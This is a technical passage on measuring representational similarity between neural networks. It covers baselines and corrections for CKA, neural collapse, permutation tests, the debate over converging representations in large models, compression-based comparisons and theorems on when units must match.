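Shared inputs and matching answers can explain a high similarity score between two zero-loss networks. Near the input, two networks can have a CKA of almost 1 before any training, because images that look alike produce similar activations in each network. In the last hidden layer, two image classifiers can have a CKA of exactly 1 because both have fitted the same labels very thoroughly. Using too few inputs also raises the score, even for two tables of random numbers. Interpreting a raw score therefore requires a baseline, the score that one of these causes would produce alone.

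### Inputs that already resemble each other

Two photographs of snow have similar pixel values, and random weighted sums of the pixels mostly keep them close. The early layers of an untrained network therefore preserve much of the pattern of distances between inputs. If two networks both do this, their similarity matrices resemble the similarity matrix of the inputs and so resemble each other.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two random networks from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet by adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every weight. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, the CKA between the first layers of the two random networks was 0.99. The original network and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10 scored 0.95, although they should have had much more in common.

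Their correction removes whatever part of each similarity matrix the inputs can predict. Let K be a layer's similarity matrix and K₀ the similarity matrix of the raw inputs. Treating both as long lists of numbers, one regresses the first on the second and keeps the remainder:

α = ⟨K, K₀⟩ / ⟨K₀, K₀⟩

dK = K − αK₀

Here ⟨K, K₀⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products, as in CKA. One does the subtraction for both networks and computes CKA from the two remainders. A remainder can have negative eigenvalues, which an actual similarity matrix never has, so Cui and colleagues first set these to zero and rescale the rest. In their example, the correction lowered the score to 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained ones, so the trained pair now scored higher, as expected.

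The toy networks B and C solve different tasks but had a CKA of 1, which came entirely from the inputs. Both copy the input into the hidden layer, so if the inputs are centred too, K equals K₀, α is 1 and the correction leaves nothing. For network A, whose single hidden unit merges inputs with the same label, α is 4/3. The remainder is 4/3 for two different inputs that share a label and −2/3 for two that don't, so the label structure remains.

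The correction helps mainly in early layers. Cui and colleagues trained 50 ResNets on CIFAR-10, compared each with the ImageNet network, and checked whether the score was clearly higher than the scores between random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, corrected CKA passed this test for all 50 pairs, while ordinary CKA passed for none or for 28%, depending on how they made the random networks. From the fifth block on, neither version passed for more than 4% of pairs. The regression can also remove too much: if a task requires both networks to preserve some of the input's layout, it removes that part of their agreement as well.

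Features that occur together in the inputs can make two networks look more alike than they are, just as similar pixels can. Photographs that show a cat's ears usually show its tail too. If one network has a unit that detects ears and another has a unit that detects tails, the two units are active on nearly the same photographs and would score as similar on all the usual measures.

Representation inversion can separate such features. It starts with a picture from a different class, such as a toucan, and adjusts the pixels by gradient descent until the first network's layer responds as it does to a particular cat. If that network relies only on tails, the result should be a toucan with a cat's tail. The picture has no cat's ears, so the ear unit in the second network stays inactive. Comparing the networks on many such pictures tests whether they rely on the same features. Nine architectures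 trained on ImageNet had an average CKA of 0.67 on ordinary validation images and much lower scores on the adjusted ones. Scores were higher for networks trained to resist adversarial changes, which are small alterations to an image that cause wrong answers.

This last result suggests that the adjusted pixels may form a faint pattern that affects only the first network, rather than a recognisable tail. A low score would then show that the networks respond differently to strange inputs, but not necessarily that they rely on different features of ordinary photographs.

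### Why collapsed layers have a CKA of exactly 1

The labels have their strongest effect in the last hidden layer. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three families of image classifiers on seven datasets and kept training long after the training error was nearly zero. All the networks approached neural collapse, in which the last hidden layer maps every training image in a class to the same point and the points for different classes are equally far apart. With three classes the points form an equilateral triangle, and with four a regular tetrahedron.

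Suppose there are C classes with equally many training images in each, and the collapse is complete. After centring, every image in class c has the same list of activations, m_c. All these lists have the same length r, and every pair has the same dot product, say x. Because the classes are balanced, centring makes the C lists add up to zero. Taking the dot product of m_c with this sum gives

r² + (C − 1)x = 0, so x = −r²/(C − 1)

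The similarity matrix is therefore r²M, where M has a 1 wherever two images share a label and −1/(C − 1) everywhere else. M depends only on the labels. A second collapsed network, with lists of length s, has the matrix s²M, and so

CKA = ⟨r²M, s²M⟩ / (‖r²M‖ ‖s²M‖) = r²s²‖M‖² / (r²s²‖M‖²) = 1

Network A is the smallest example, with two classes and r = 1.

This derivation doesn't involve the earlier layers. One network could recognise cats by their ears and another could have memorised every photograph, and their last layers would still have a CKA of 1 on the training set. Two networks that had collapsed on the same random labels would also score 1. CCA, Procrustes with normalisation and RSA with Euclidean distances would give perfect scores too, since the two last layers differ only by a rotation and a scale factor.

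Nearest-neighbour overlap is an exception, because in a nearly collapsed layer an image's nearest neighbours depend on the tiny differences that remain within its class. With 5,000 images per class and k = 10, two networks whose remaining differences were unrelated would share only about 0.2% of their neighbours. The same two layers can therefore have high CKA and very low nearest-neighbour overlap.

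The layer needs at least C − 1 units to hold the arrangement, because the C centred points add up to zero and so span C − 1 directions. *Imitate Optimal Policy* (2025) gives this condition. Papyan and colleagues' formal definition assumes at least C units, one more than the points need. Ten classes need nine units, and a ResNet18 with 512 units in its last hidden layer cannot collapse fully on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) reports that a ResNet18 whose last hidden layer was only as wide as the number of classes generalised as well as the usual version.

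Balance in the training set matters because Papyan and colleagues observed this arrangement in networks trained on balanced sets, and unbalanced training may lead to a different one. But once two networks have collapsed in this way, the CKA between them is 1 on any selection of training images that includes at least two classes, balanced or not, because the class points are still equally far apart.

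Real networks approach full collapse without reaching it, but CKA can be high long before then. Suppose that half of each layer's variance lies between ten classes, spread evenly over nine directions. The other half lies within the classes, spread over 100 directions that have nothing in common between the two networks. With many images, CKA is then about

(1/9) / (1/9 + 1/100) ≈ 0.92

Half the variation in each network is unrelated to the other network, yet the score suggests near-identity.

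The effect may extend beyond the last layer, since *From Coefficients to Directions* (2025) cites evidence that a similar arrangement develops gradually through the intermediate layers. One remedy is to subtract each class's average activation before computing CKA, which leaves only the differences between images with the same label. Another is to use held-out images, on which the collapse is usually less complete. An accurate classifier will still group most of these images by class, however.

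### Too few inputs, too many units

CKA also depends on the shape of the two tables of activations. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for two tables of independent random numbers with n inputs and with p and q units:

CKA ≈ √(p / (p + n + 1)) × √(q / (q + n + 1))

For two layers of 512 units, this gives about 0.91 with 50 inputs, 0.33 with 1,024 inputs and 0.05 with 10,000. A score of 0.9 on a small sample may therefore be no evidence that the layers are similar.

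Murphy and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They compared image networks with brain recordings from people looking at the same photographs. When they shuffled the recordings so that each was paired with the wrong photograph, ordinary CKA fell only slightly for fMRI recordings and not at all for MEG recordings.

The inflation comes from the diagonals of the similarity matrices. An input's dot product with itself is always positive and often large, so the two diagonals overlap whether or not the networks have anything in common. Debiased CKA sets both diagonals to zero and corrects for the effect of centring. *MIRCID* (2026), a paper on modelling how drugs work, writes the formula out in full. With K and L as the two similarity matrices after this change, the corrected overlap is

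h(K, L) = (a + b − c) / (n(n − 3))

a = ⟨K, L⟩

b = ΣK × ΣL / ((n − 1)(n − 2))

c = 2 × Σ(KL) / (n − 2)

Here Σ adds up all the entries of a matrix, and KL is the ordinary matrix product. The score is then

debiased CKA = h(K, L) / √(h(K, K) × h(L, L))

Debiased CKA ranges from −1 to 1 and needs at least four inputs. In Murphy and colleagues' tests, it was about zero for random and shuffled data. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding noise to a language model's representations raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA.

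A one-unit network with activations of 1 and −1 can split the four toy inputs into two pairs in three ways. Two such networks have an ordinary CKA of 1 if they make the same split and 0 if they don't, so the average for random splits is 1/3. Their debiased CKA is 1 for the same split and −0.5 for a different one, so the correction lowers the average to 0.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of ordinary CKA when one pairs the inputs of two networks at random:

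√(PR₁ × PR₂) / (n − 1)

The participation ratio (PR) measures how many directions a layer effectively uses. It is the square of the sum of a centred similarity matrix's eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. PR is 1 for network A and 3 for network B, so the baseline for the pair is √3/3 (about 0.58), which equals their CKA. The baseline for B and C is 3/3 = 1, which also equals their CKA, so neither score was better than chance. For debiased CKA, the average by chance is zero and the standard deviation is √(2/(n(n − 3))), or about 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs.

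*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) finds that the usual debiased formula can give very low scores to perfectly aligned representations if one has recorded only some of the units. This is a serious problem for brain recordings, but less so for artificial networks, where one can usually record every unit.

A permutation test works for any similarity measure, including those without a debiased formula. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, set it out as follows:

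1. Compute the score s for the correctly paired inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of one network's table and compute the score again. Repeat this, for example, 200 times.
3. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as s, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.
4. To get a calibrated score, find the threshold τ that only about 5% of all the scores exceed, and compute (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if this is negative.

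With a raw score of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2. If the reported score is the highest among many pairs of layers, each shuffle must apply the same new order to every layer, and the highest score must then be found again. Two 40-layer networks have 1,600 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,600 chance scores will usually be well above their average.

The test's null hypothesis is that the two networks' responses are unrelated. Shuffling all the rows removes any relationship between them, including the part due to shared inputs and labels, so even two untrained networks will often produce a significant result. For classifiers, shuffling only among images with the same label is more informative. This keeps the similarity due to the labels, so a significant result shows that the networks also respond similarly to individual images. Two fully collapsed networks would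 not produce a significant result in this version, because every shuffle would leave their CKA at 1.

### A ladder of controls

Formulas can remove the effects of pixel similarity and sample size, but not everything that follows from fitting the same data. For that, one needs comparisons between other networks, with the same inputs, layer and measure. Four are especially useful:

| Comparison | What the two networks share | What a higher score between the trained networks suggests |
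|---|---|---|
| Two untrained networks | Inputs and architecture | Training made the networks more alike |
| Two networks fitted to random labels | Inputs, architecture and a perfect fit | The real relation between inputs and labels matters |
| A trained network and an altered copy with the same outputs | All outputs on the stated inputs | Equal outputs don't force the score to be so high |
| Two independent retrainings | Everything except the random seed | The networks are more alike than separate runs usually are |

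The similarity between untrained networks shows how much similarity the inputs and the architecture produce. It is a better baseline than zero, especially in early layers, as Cui and colleagues' random networks show.

Networks trained on random labels can serve as a baseline in two ways. If two networks fit the same random labels, they share inputs and labels, but no rule connects the two. A higher similarity score between networks trained on true labels then suggests that the rule accounts for some of their similarity. If the two networks fit different random labels, they share only the inputs and the fact of being trained on them, so comparing them with untrained networks shows how training affects similarity regardless of the labels. The random-label networks should fit their training data as perfectly as the true-label networks do, or the difference in similarity will partly reflect how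 well each pair fits.

The altered copy shows how far the score can fall while the outputs stay the same. Researchers can stretch or rescale the hidden layer, or add units that don't affect the outputs, and look for the change that lowers the score most. If some copy scores 0.2, then equal outputs don't guarantee a score above 0.2, and something else must account for most of the agreement between retrained networks that score 0.8. If no copy scores below 0.8, the outputs may largely determine the score, or the search may have missed the right change.

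Retraining the same network independently shows what score to expect when nothing important differs. A CKA of 0.7 between a wide network and a narrow one looks low if two wide networks usually score 0.95, but not if they usually score 0.7. This takes several runs, because one pair doesn't show how much the score varies.

It is tempting to subtract each score from the next and report that inputs account for so much of the similarity and labels for so much. But the differences don't have to add up. Suppose a similarity matrix can contain an input part, a label part and a private part that no other network shares, all of equal size and unrelated to each other. CKA is then:

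| Parts in each network | CKA |
|---|---|
| Private only | 0 |
| Inputs and private | 1/2 |
| Labels and private | 1/2 |
| Inputs, labels and private | 2/3 |

Adding the labels raises the score by 1/2 if the inputs haven't been added yet, but by only 1/6 if they have, so no single number measures the labels' contribution.

Real inputs and labels are also correlated. For example, photographs of ships tend to have blue backgrounds, so the same similarity between networks can be attributed to either the inputs or the labels. A gap between scores can also be negative. In Cui and colleagues' example, the trained pair scored 0.04 less than the random pair, presumably because training had replaced some of the pixels' original layout with something more useful. Each gap measures something different, so it is best to report all the scores rather than a single percentage.

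### Independent runs can only have common causes

Suppose two training runs use the same data and procedure, including the architecture, the optimiser and the way of choosing random starting weights. If each run draws its own random numbers and nothing passes between the runs, the two trained networks are statistically independent given the data and procedure.

Networks from independent training runs can still be similar, just as two dice with the same hidden weight will usually both land on six although neither affects the other. Each run draws a network from the same distribution, and the networks will be alike if that distribution is narrow. Any resemblance beyond chance must therefore come from the data and the training procedure. This argument no longer applies in this form if one network starts from the other's weights or learns from its outputs, because the runs are then not independent.

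Only their data and training could make two retrained networks similar. The open question is how much of the similarity the fit alone accounts for, and how much depends on which of the many perfect fits training tends to find. Answering this directly would require comparing retrained networks with typical members of the whole solution manifold. No standard method can sample that manifold fairly for a large network, and what counts as typical depends on how one describes the weights. The altered copies are a rough substitute because they show some of the variation that a perfect fit allows.

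Shi and colleagues measured the difference in a small linear autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. They counted two runs as similar if their CKA was at least 0.99. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs passed at any finite sample size, and none of 500 pairs passed when they calculated the result for unlimited data. With weight decay, agreement was reliable from 4,096 training examples upwards. All these networks solved the task about equally well, so the fit alone didn't determine the arrangement of the hidden layer. That depended on whether training used weight decay, and more data didn't help without it.

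The results for image networks were less clear. With weight decay, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on both distances and nearest neighbours in the part of the network that Shi and colleagues examined. But without weight decay and with 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs still agreed on nearest neighbours, which contradicted the researchers' prediction.

Researchers can also vary the common causes. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks whose training sets or tasks overlapped to different degrees. In one experiment, both networks received the same images, each containing a coloured shape and a digit. One network might learn to name the shape and the other the digit, or both might learn to name the shape, digit and colour together. Across nearly all the models they tested, similarity was higher when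 the data or tasks overlapped more, and overlap in both had the strongest effect.

The coloured-shape experiment holds the inputs fixed while changing the labels. However, the number of classes also rose from about ten at the lowest overlap to 800 at the highest. More detailed labels might make networks more alike even without greater overlap, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of sharing a task.

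### The dispute over converging representations

The most prominent argument about baselines concerns large models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that the representations of different AI models are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. Their main evidence is that larger vision models and language models are more alike in which things they represent as similar. They tested this with 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, giving the pictures to the vision models and the captions to the language models. They measured nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 10, which is the fraction of an item's ten nearest neighbours that two models share.

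The same questions about baselines arise for these models, because larger models have more and wider layers. But most of these models are not zero-loss networks, and a vision model and a language model don't share labels the way two classifiers do.

Gröger and colleagues used their permutation test to calibrate similarity scores for 204 pairs of models. Calibration reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. With Procrustes, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but with nearest-neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the overall layout or the distances between neighbours, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

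Shi and colleagues reply that the calibration may have removed the CKA trend. Gröger and colleagues took the highest score over all pairs of layers and subtracted a threshold based on the highest chance scores. For CKA, the chance score depends on how many directions a layer effectively uses, so the threshold can come from one pair of layers and the observed maximum from another. Suppose a small model has a maximum of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, and a large one has 0.50 and 0.35. The calibrated score, (maximum − threshold) / (1 − threshold), falls from 0.33 to 0.23, even though the best-matching layers are more alike in the large model.

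They tested this in four families of language models. The trend in the table is the rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA with a vision model, averaged over vision models.

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With the layers fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in every family. Debiased CKA, whose chance score is zero for every layer, also kept its trend. These results are good evidence that the loss of the CKA trend depends on the method, but they aren't strong evidence that the overall layouts are converging, because two of the families had only three model sizes each. The trends also depended on how the activations were prepared. Under a simpler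 normalisation, both the CKA trend and the nearest-neighbour trend at the middle layer of BLOOMZ became strongly negative.

The nearest-neighbour result also depends on the size of the set. In a set of 1,024 items, ten neighbours are about 1% of the items, so they needn't be very close. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues enlarged the set to 15 million items in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It stayed stable when they enlarged the neighbourhoods in proportion. For example, both models might group cars together, but the vision model might match a car with others in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with captions about the same make.

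Shi and colleagues point out that the ten nearest neighbours in a larger set lie closer to each item, which makes the test stricter. That explains part of the fall, but some pairs of models still pass. In their own experiment, they enlarged the set from 256 to 16,384 images. Overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while overlap between copies of one language model trained from different seeds hardly changed. The copies serve as a control, showing that agreement at this finer scale is possible but that vision and language models lack it.

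*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that convergence extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, the paper links all the items in a minimum spanning tree, the network with the smallest total length that connects them. After calibration, more capable models shared more links, but the trend weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match. The tree is less global than it sounds, because it always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of those the models shared.

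The choice of captions also matters. Koepke and colleagues found that the newest language models no longer followed the original trend on the Wikipedia captions. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, recovered a clearer trend with detailed captions written by people. The correlation between alignment and performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.66 with these captions, compared with 0.46 on the Wikipedia set. It was still 0.59 after they shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality probably matters more than length. Alignment did not correlate significantly with performance on mathematics problems.

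Herbst and colleagues also compared the scores with those of untrained models, models trained to match pictures with text, and pairs of models for the same kind of input. With good captions, separately trained vision and language models had a neighbour overlap of just over 0.3. This was higher than for CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, but well below the roughly 0.5 for two vision models or two language models.

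The evidence supports a partial resemblance, well above chance and strongest for broad categories. Whether it grows with ability depends on the captions, the layers and the measure. The cause of the resemblance is harder to establish. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a representation combines a model with the data it is given, so the models alone are unlikely to explain the agreement. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar internal structures might reflect the same spurious correlations rather than a grasp of the same reality.

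Calibration by shuffling cannot show whether models agree because they model the same world or because they learned from the same websites. Pairing captions with the wrong pictures destroys both kinds of agreement. Separating the two causes would require varying how much the models' training data overlap, which Li and colleagues have done only with small models.

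## Comparing the networks after compression

A network with spare capacity can have internal activity that doesn't affect its output. Networks from two training runs may differ in this activity, which lowers their similarity score even if they solve the task in the same way. They may also encode the same unneeded details of the inputs, which raises the score even if they solve the task differently. One way to deal with both problems is to compress each network until little remains except what the task requires, and then compare the compressed networks.

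Three kinds of compression are common. Pruning deletes weights or whole units, rank reduction confines a layer's activity to fewer directions, and quantisation rounds the weights to a coarser set of values.

### Removing activity that the output ignores

Suppose a network has one hidden unit, with activity (1, 1, −1, −1) on four training inputs. A second network has the same unit plus an unused one, whose activity is k·(1, −1, 1, −1) and whose outgoing weight is zero. The unused unit adds k² times its own pattern to the similarity matrix. The two patterns are orthogonal, so the addition doesn't overlap with the first network's matrix at all and only makes the second network's matrix larger, by a factor of √(1 + k⁴). Therefore

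CKA = 1/√(1 + k⁴)

When only one network has an unused unit, CKA is 0.71 for k = 1 and 0.24 for k = 2, although the networks have the same outputs and compute them in the same way. Pruning the unused unit restores CKA to 1. If both networks have an unused unit and the two units' patterns are unrelated, CKA falls to 0.5 for k = 1 and 0.06 for k = 2.

Pruning whole units can leave activity that doesn't affect the output. Network B from the earlier examples copies four one-hot inputs into four hidden units with outgoing weights of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Deleting any unit would change an output, although the output depends on only one direction of the layer's activity. Rank reduction can remove the other directions by projecting the activity onto (1, 1, −1, −1). This changes the first input's activity from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), and the output is still 1.

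After this change, B's CKA with the one-unit network A rises from 0.58 to 1. Network C has the same hidden layer as B but a different task, and projecting its activity onto its own readout direction lowers its CKA with B from 1 to 0. The projections therefore correct both misleading scores. However, they have to keep the directions that affect the output, which may not be the ones with the most variance. B's centred activity varies equally in three directions, so variance alone can't identify the one that affects the output.

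Compression can't remove differences in how a network stretches the activity it uses. The elephant network's task needs all 16 of its hidden dimensions, so compression leaves the elephant in place because deleting any dimension would raise the loss.

Some of this stretching changes the effect of quantisation. Rounding weights to multiples of 0.25 leaves the one-unit network with w₁ = w₂ = 1 unchanged, but if w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, the second weight becomes 0 and so does every output. Rounding acts much like noise in the weights, and the linear networks most robust to suitably scaled weight noise all have the same similarity matrix. But quantisation doesn't rebalance a badly stretched network, and it may not break one either. A scheme that sets each layer's grid by the layer's largest weight would leave the network with weights 10 and 0.1 intact.

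### A procedure for compressing both networks

For two trained networks, the comparison could go as follows:

1. Choose the inputs, the layer, the similarity measure and a few permitted rises in training loss before computing any scores.
2. Compress each network separately. Find the unit or direction whose removal raises the loss least, remove it, and then test the remaining ones again.
3. Stop both networks at the same rise in loss, even if they then have different numbers of units.
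4. At each stopping point, compute the similarity between the two compressed networks and between each one and its own original.
5. Repeat the procedure with ties broken differently, and with another kind of compression. For quantisation, coarsen the grid in steps until the loss reaches each permitted rise.
6. Repeat it on control pairs, such as independent retrainings and networks fitted to random labels. Untrained networks have no fit to preserve, so match them on the number of units or directions left.

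Matching the loss is important because the same amount of pruning can affect two networks very differently. Deleting half of a network's units may do no harm if those units are unused, but a network without spare units would stop working. For classifiers, it helps to match training accuracy too, because cross-entropy also depends on the size of the logits. A network with large logits can lose much of its margin before its loss changes noticeably.

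If the similarity score rises after compression, this suggests that the networks differed mainly in unnecessary activity. A lower score suggests that what they shared was mostly unnecessary detail, or that compression kept different parts of each network.

The chance level of ordinary CKA, unlike that of debiased CKA, also changes during compression because it depends on how many directions the layers use. For two layers that each have a participation ratio of 100, and 1,024 inputs, Shi and colleagues' formula gives an average chance score of about 0.10. If compression lowers both ratios to 10, the chance score falls to about 0.01.

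### When compression gives the wrong answer

The perfect score between A and the compressed B is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because the only activity left is the label, +1 or −1. Any two networks that fit those labels would reach the same score if compressed this far. The last hidden layer of a ten-class classifier may similarly shrink to the nine directions that separate the classes, as in neural collapse. Networks fitted to the same random labels would show the same rise in similarity, so they belong among the controls. Earlier layers are more informative because they must still carry the information used to compute the label in later layers.

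Compression can also arbitrarily keep one redundant part over another. In the earlier task, the two inputs are equal and the target is the same number. Suppose two identical networks each copy the inputs into two hidden units and output the average. Either unit alone would be enough if its outgoing weight were doubled. If pruning keeps the unit for the first number in one network and the unit for the second number in the other, the networks will compute different functions. On new inputs with two unrelated numbers, the CKA between their hidden layers falls from 1 to about 0.

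Compressing the same network several times shows how much compression alone can lower the similarity score. If two pruned versions of one network have a similarity of 0.6, then a score of 0.6 between two different networks is about as high as one could expect.

Retraining the networks after pruning, which engineers often do to recover lost accuracy, is a bad idea here because training both on the same data can make them more similar. Compression guided only by training loss can also delete parts that matter on other inputs, so researchers should report held-out accuracy alongside each similarity score.

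### What researchers have measured

*Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) compares language models with versions that lack half their layers. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, performance collapsed completely, but the remaining layers still had a high CKA with the deep layers of the original model. The paper concludes that high similarity doesn't imply that a model can choose the right answer, and recommends also measuring the decision margin. This fits the earlier finding by Ding and colleagues that CKA doesn't change much until most of a layer's principal components are deleted. A compressed network can therefore look intact by CKA after losing the information it needs for the task, so a similarity curve is nearly useless without a loss curve.

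Fewer studies compare different models under pruning. Sirikova and Chan (2026), in *The Triangle of Similarity*, pruned several image models by removing the smallest weights across the whole network. CKA between each model and its pruned version often stayed above 0.8 with 40% of the weights removed, while accuracy fell much faster, especially in vision transformers.

Sirikova and Chan also compared pairs of models while pruning both. For pairs such as ResNet18 and ResNet50, similarity often stayed the same or rose slightly under moderate pruning, then declined. They suggest that pruning removed weights specific to each training run and left a shared core. For a ResNet18 and a vision transformer, similarity sometimes fell at first and rose again when few weights were left. Across 21 pairs, those more similar before pruning tended to stay similar during it, with a correlation of 0.88.

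The spare-capacity argument predicts a slight rise like this one, but the result is weak evidence for it. The paper describes the curves for pairs in words, without figures. It matches models on the share of weights removed rather than the rise in loss, and it uses only one pruning method. The late rise could mean that two badly damaged networks both pass on crude features of the images. Some details are also puzzling, such as a path of averaged weights between ResNet18 and ResNet50, which have different numbers of weights and so can't be averaged directly.

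High similarity after pruning can also come from the pruning method itself. The method in *Pruning Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) generates candidate subnetworks and keeps the one with the highest CKA to its parent. This may preserve accuracy well, but the resulting CKA isn't independent evidence that the parent had a stable core.

None of this settles the question for zero-loss networks. The most direct test would be to train many pairs of networks separately until they fit the same data perfectly, compress them to the same loss, and compare the change in their similarity with the change in control pairs. There is very little evidence on such pairs, and even less on quantised ones.

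### How many bits two networks share

Description length, a more general way to think about compression, is the number of bits needed to write something down so that an agreed decoder can reconstruct it. With the best code, an event of probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin flip takes 1 bit and a uniformly random choice among ten labels takes about 3.32 bits.

The compressed size must also include the decoder's length. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, gives the example of the Hutter Prize, a competition to compress a fixed text from Wikipedia. If the decoder's length didn't count, an entrant could put the whole text in the decoder and submit an empty file. A zero-loss network can hide information in the same way. It reproduces all the training labels from the images only because its weights contain whatever is needed to do so.

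This gives a lower limit on the description length of networks that fit random labels. The 50,000 random labels of CIFAR10 contain about 166,000 bits, so a network that reproduces them from the images must usually take at least that many bits to describe. Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network has about 1.65 million weights, stored in 53 million bits at ordinary 32-bit precision. The limit is only about a tenth of a bit per weight, so nearly all of the stored precision could in principle be irrelevant to the fit.

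For two networks, the natural measure of shared structure is the saving from describing them together:

saving = L(A) + L(B) − L(A, B)

Here L(A) is the description length of network A, and L(A, B) is the length of a joint description of A and B. If the networks had nothing in common, the saving from describing them jointly would be about zero.

A large saving from describing two networks together may reflect only shared data. Suppose the decoder already has the CIFAR10 images and the training program. One can then describe a network by its labels and its 32-bit random seed, and the decoder can retrain it exactly. For two networks fitted to the same random labels, each description takes about 166,000 bits. A joint description lists the labels once and adds both seeds, which also saves about 166,000 bits. The saving is almost the full length of either description, no matter how differently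 the two networks work internally.

Giving the decoder the labels as well removes this saving, but it also leaves no shared information to measure. Each network can then be described by its 32-bit seed, and knowing one seed doesn't help to describe the other. This is unavoidable with independent training runs, since they share no information beyond their data and procedure.

A useful code must therefore be less powerful. It might be unable to run the training program, and instead describe B by reordering A's units and then listing a correction to each weight. For a layer with 200 units, specifying the order takes about 1,245 bits. If the layer has 40,000 incoming weights and knowing A saves half a bit on each, the net saving is close to 19,000 bits. But this is just another similarity measure, which ignores the order of the units but not rotations, and it needs the same baselines as CKA.

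Demski points out that the shortest program that outputs some data can be an incomprehensible mess, so two short descriptions of the same task won't necessarily have matching parts. A stronger reason to expect matching parts has to come from the task.

### When a hard task makes units match

The contravariance principle is the idea that harder tasks leave fewer solutions. In *Contravariance Theory*, Daniel Yamins and Aran Nayebi give a mathematical version of it and study when a linear match between two networks' layers implies that the individual units match.

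Suppose, for example, that the inputs fill a plane with coordinates x₁ and x₂. Before the ReLU, one network's two units compute x₁ and x₂, while another's compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Linear regression can predict either pair perfectly from the other. After the ReLU, the first network's activity bends along the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, and the second network's bends along the diagonals. A linear map can't move a bend, so if the next layer uses these units, the two networks won't match linearly at that layer. If two networks match at both layers, their bends must coincide, and so must their units, apart from order and scale.

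Let d be the number of units in the layer of network A, and let m be the smallest number of used units with which any network of that architecture can reach the required loss. The theorem is then

share of A's units with an exact match in B ≥ m/d

If the task requires 80 units, the theorem guarantees that at least 80% of the units match in a layer of 100, but only 8% in a layer of 1,000. The other units may match too.

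The assumptions are strong:

- A linear map, plus a constant, turns A's weighted sums into B's exactly, both at this layer and at the next. The map must not merge different activity patterns.
- The units are ReLU or softplus units. Softplus, log(1 + e^t), is a smooth version of ReLU.
- The units being matched are "used" in both networks. For ReLU, this means that the inputs fall on both sides of the unit's switching point, the next layer reads the unit, and no other unit switches at the same place. Softplus units have to meet a similar condition.
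- The activity patterns fill a continuous region instead of forming a finite set of points.
- Network A reaches the loss for which m was defined.

The fourth assumption may not hold for zero-loss networks, because a training set is finite and two networks that match on every training example could still bend in different places between those examples. The theorem also counts only nonlinear units. A purely linear network can solve the task in the small example, so m is 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing about networks A and B.

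Compression could improve the guarantee. If one could prune a 1,000-unit layer to 100 units and the task still required 80, the bound would rise from 0.08 to 0.8. However, the two pruned networks would have to match linearly at both layers, and pruning doesn't ensure that. It is also hard to estimate m, the minimum number of units the task requires. Yamins and Nayebi suggest using pruning curves, narrow bottlenecks or retraining at smaller widths. Each of these can show that some number of units is enough, but not that every network needs that many. Pruning to 100 units therefore shows that m is at most 100, whereas the guarantee needs a lower limit on m.

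They argue that m/d is often moderate or high in real networks, because a network can have more weights than necessary without having many unneeded units in a given layer. They also point out that language models keep improving as they get larger, and take this as a sign that the extra capacity is useful. This is plausible for broad tasks like predicting text, but less convincing for a large network that fits a small dataset perfectly. Nobody has measured m directly in either case.

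Exact linear matches don't occur in practice, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version. It counts units that match to a chosen accuracy and subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the mismatch at the two layers. The penalty includes a constant that depends on the set of networks considered. The paper doesn't calculate this constant, so the formula can't yet turn measured errors into a usable number.

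According to another theorem in the paper, if two networks match linearly at a late layer and every earlier layer is minimal, their units match in those earlier layers too, except for a set of weights with probability zero. Minimal means, roughly, that no unit in the layer duplicates or cancels what others do. Yamins and Nayebi call this backward spread of matching "zippering". The theorem would give a conditional answer to the question Nielsen and colleagues left open, of what equal outputs imply about layers before the last.

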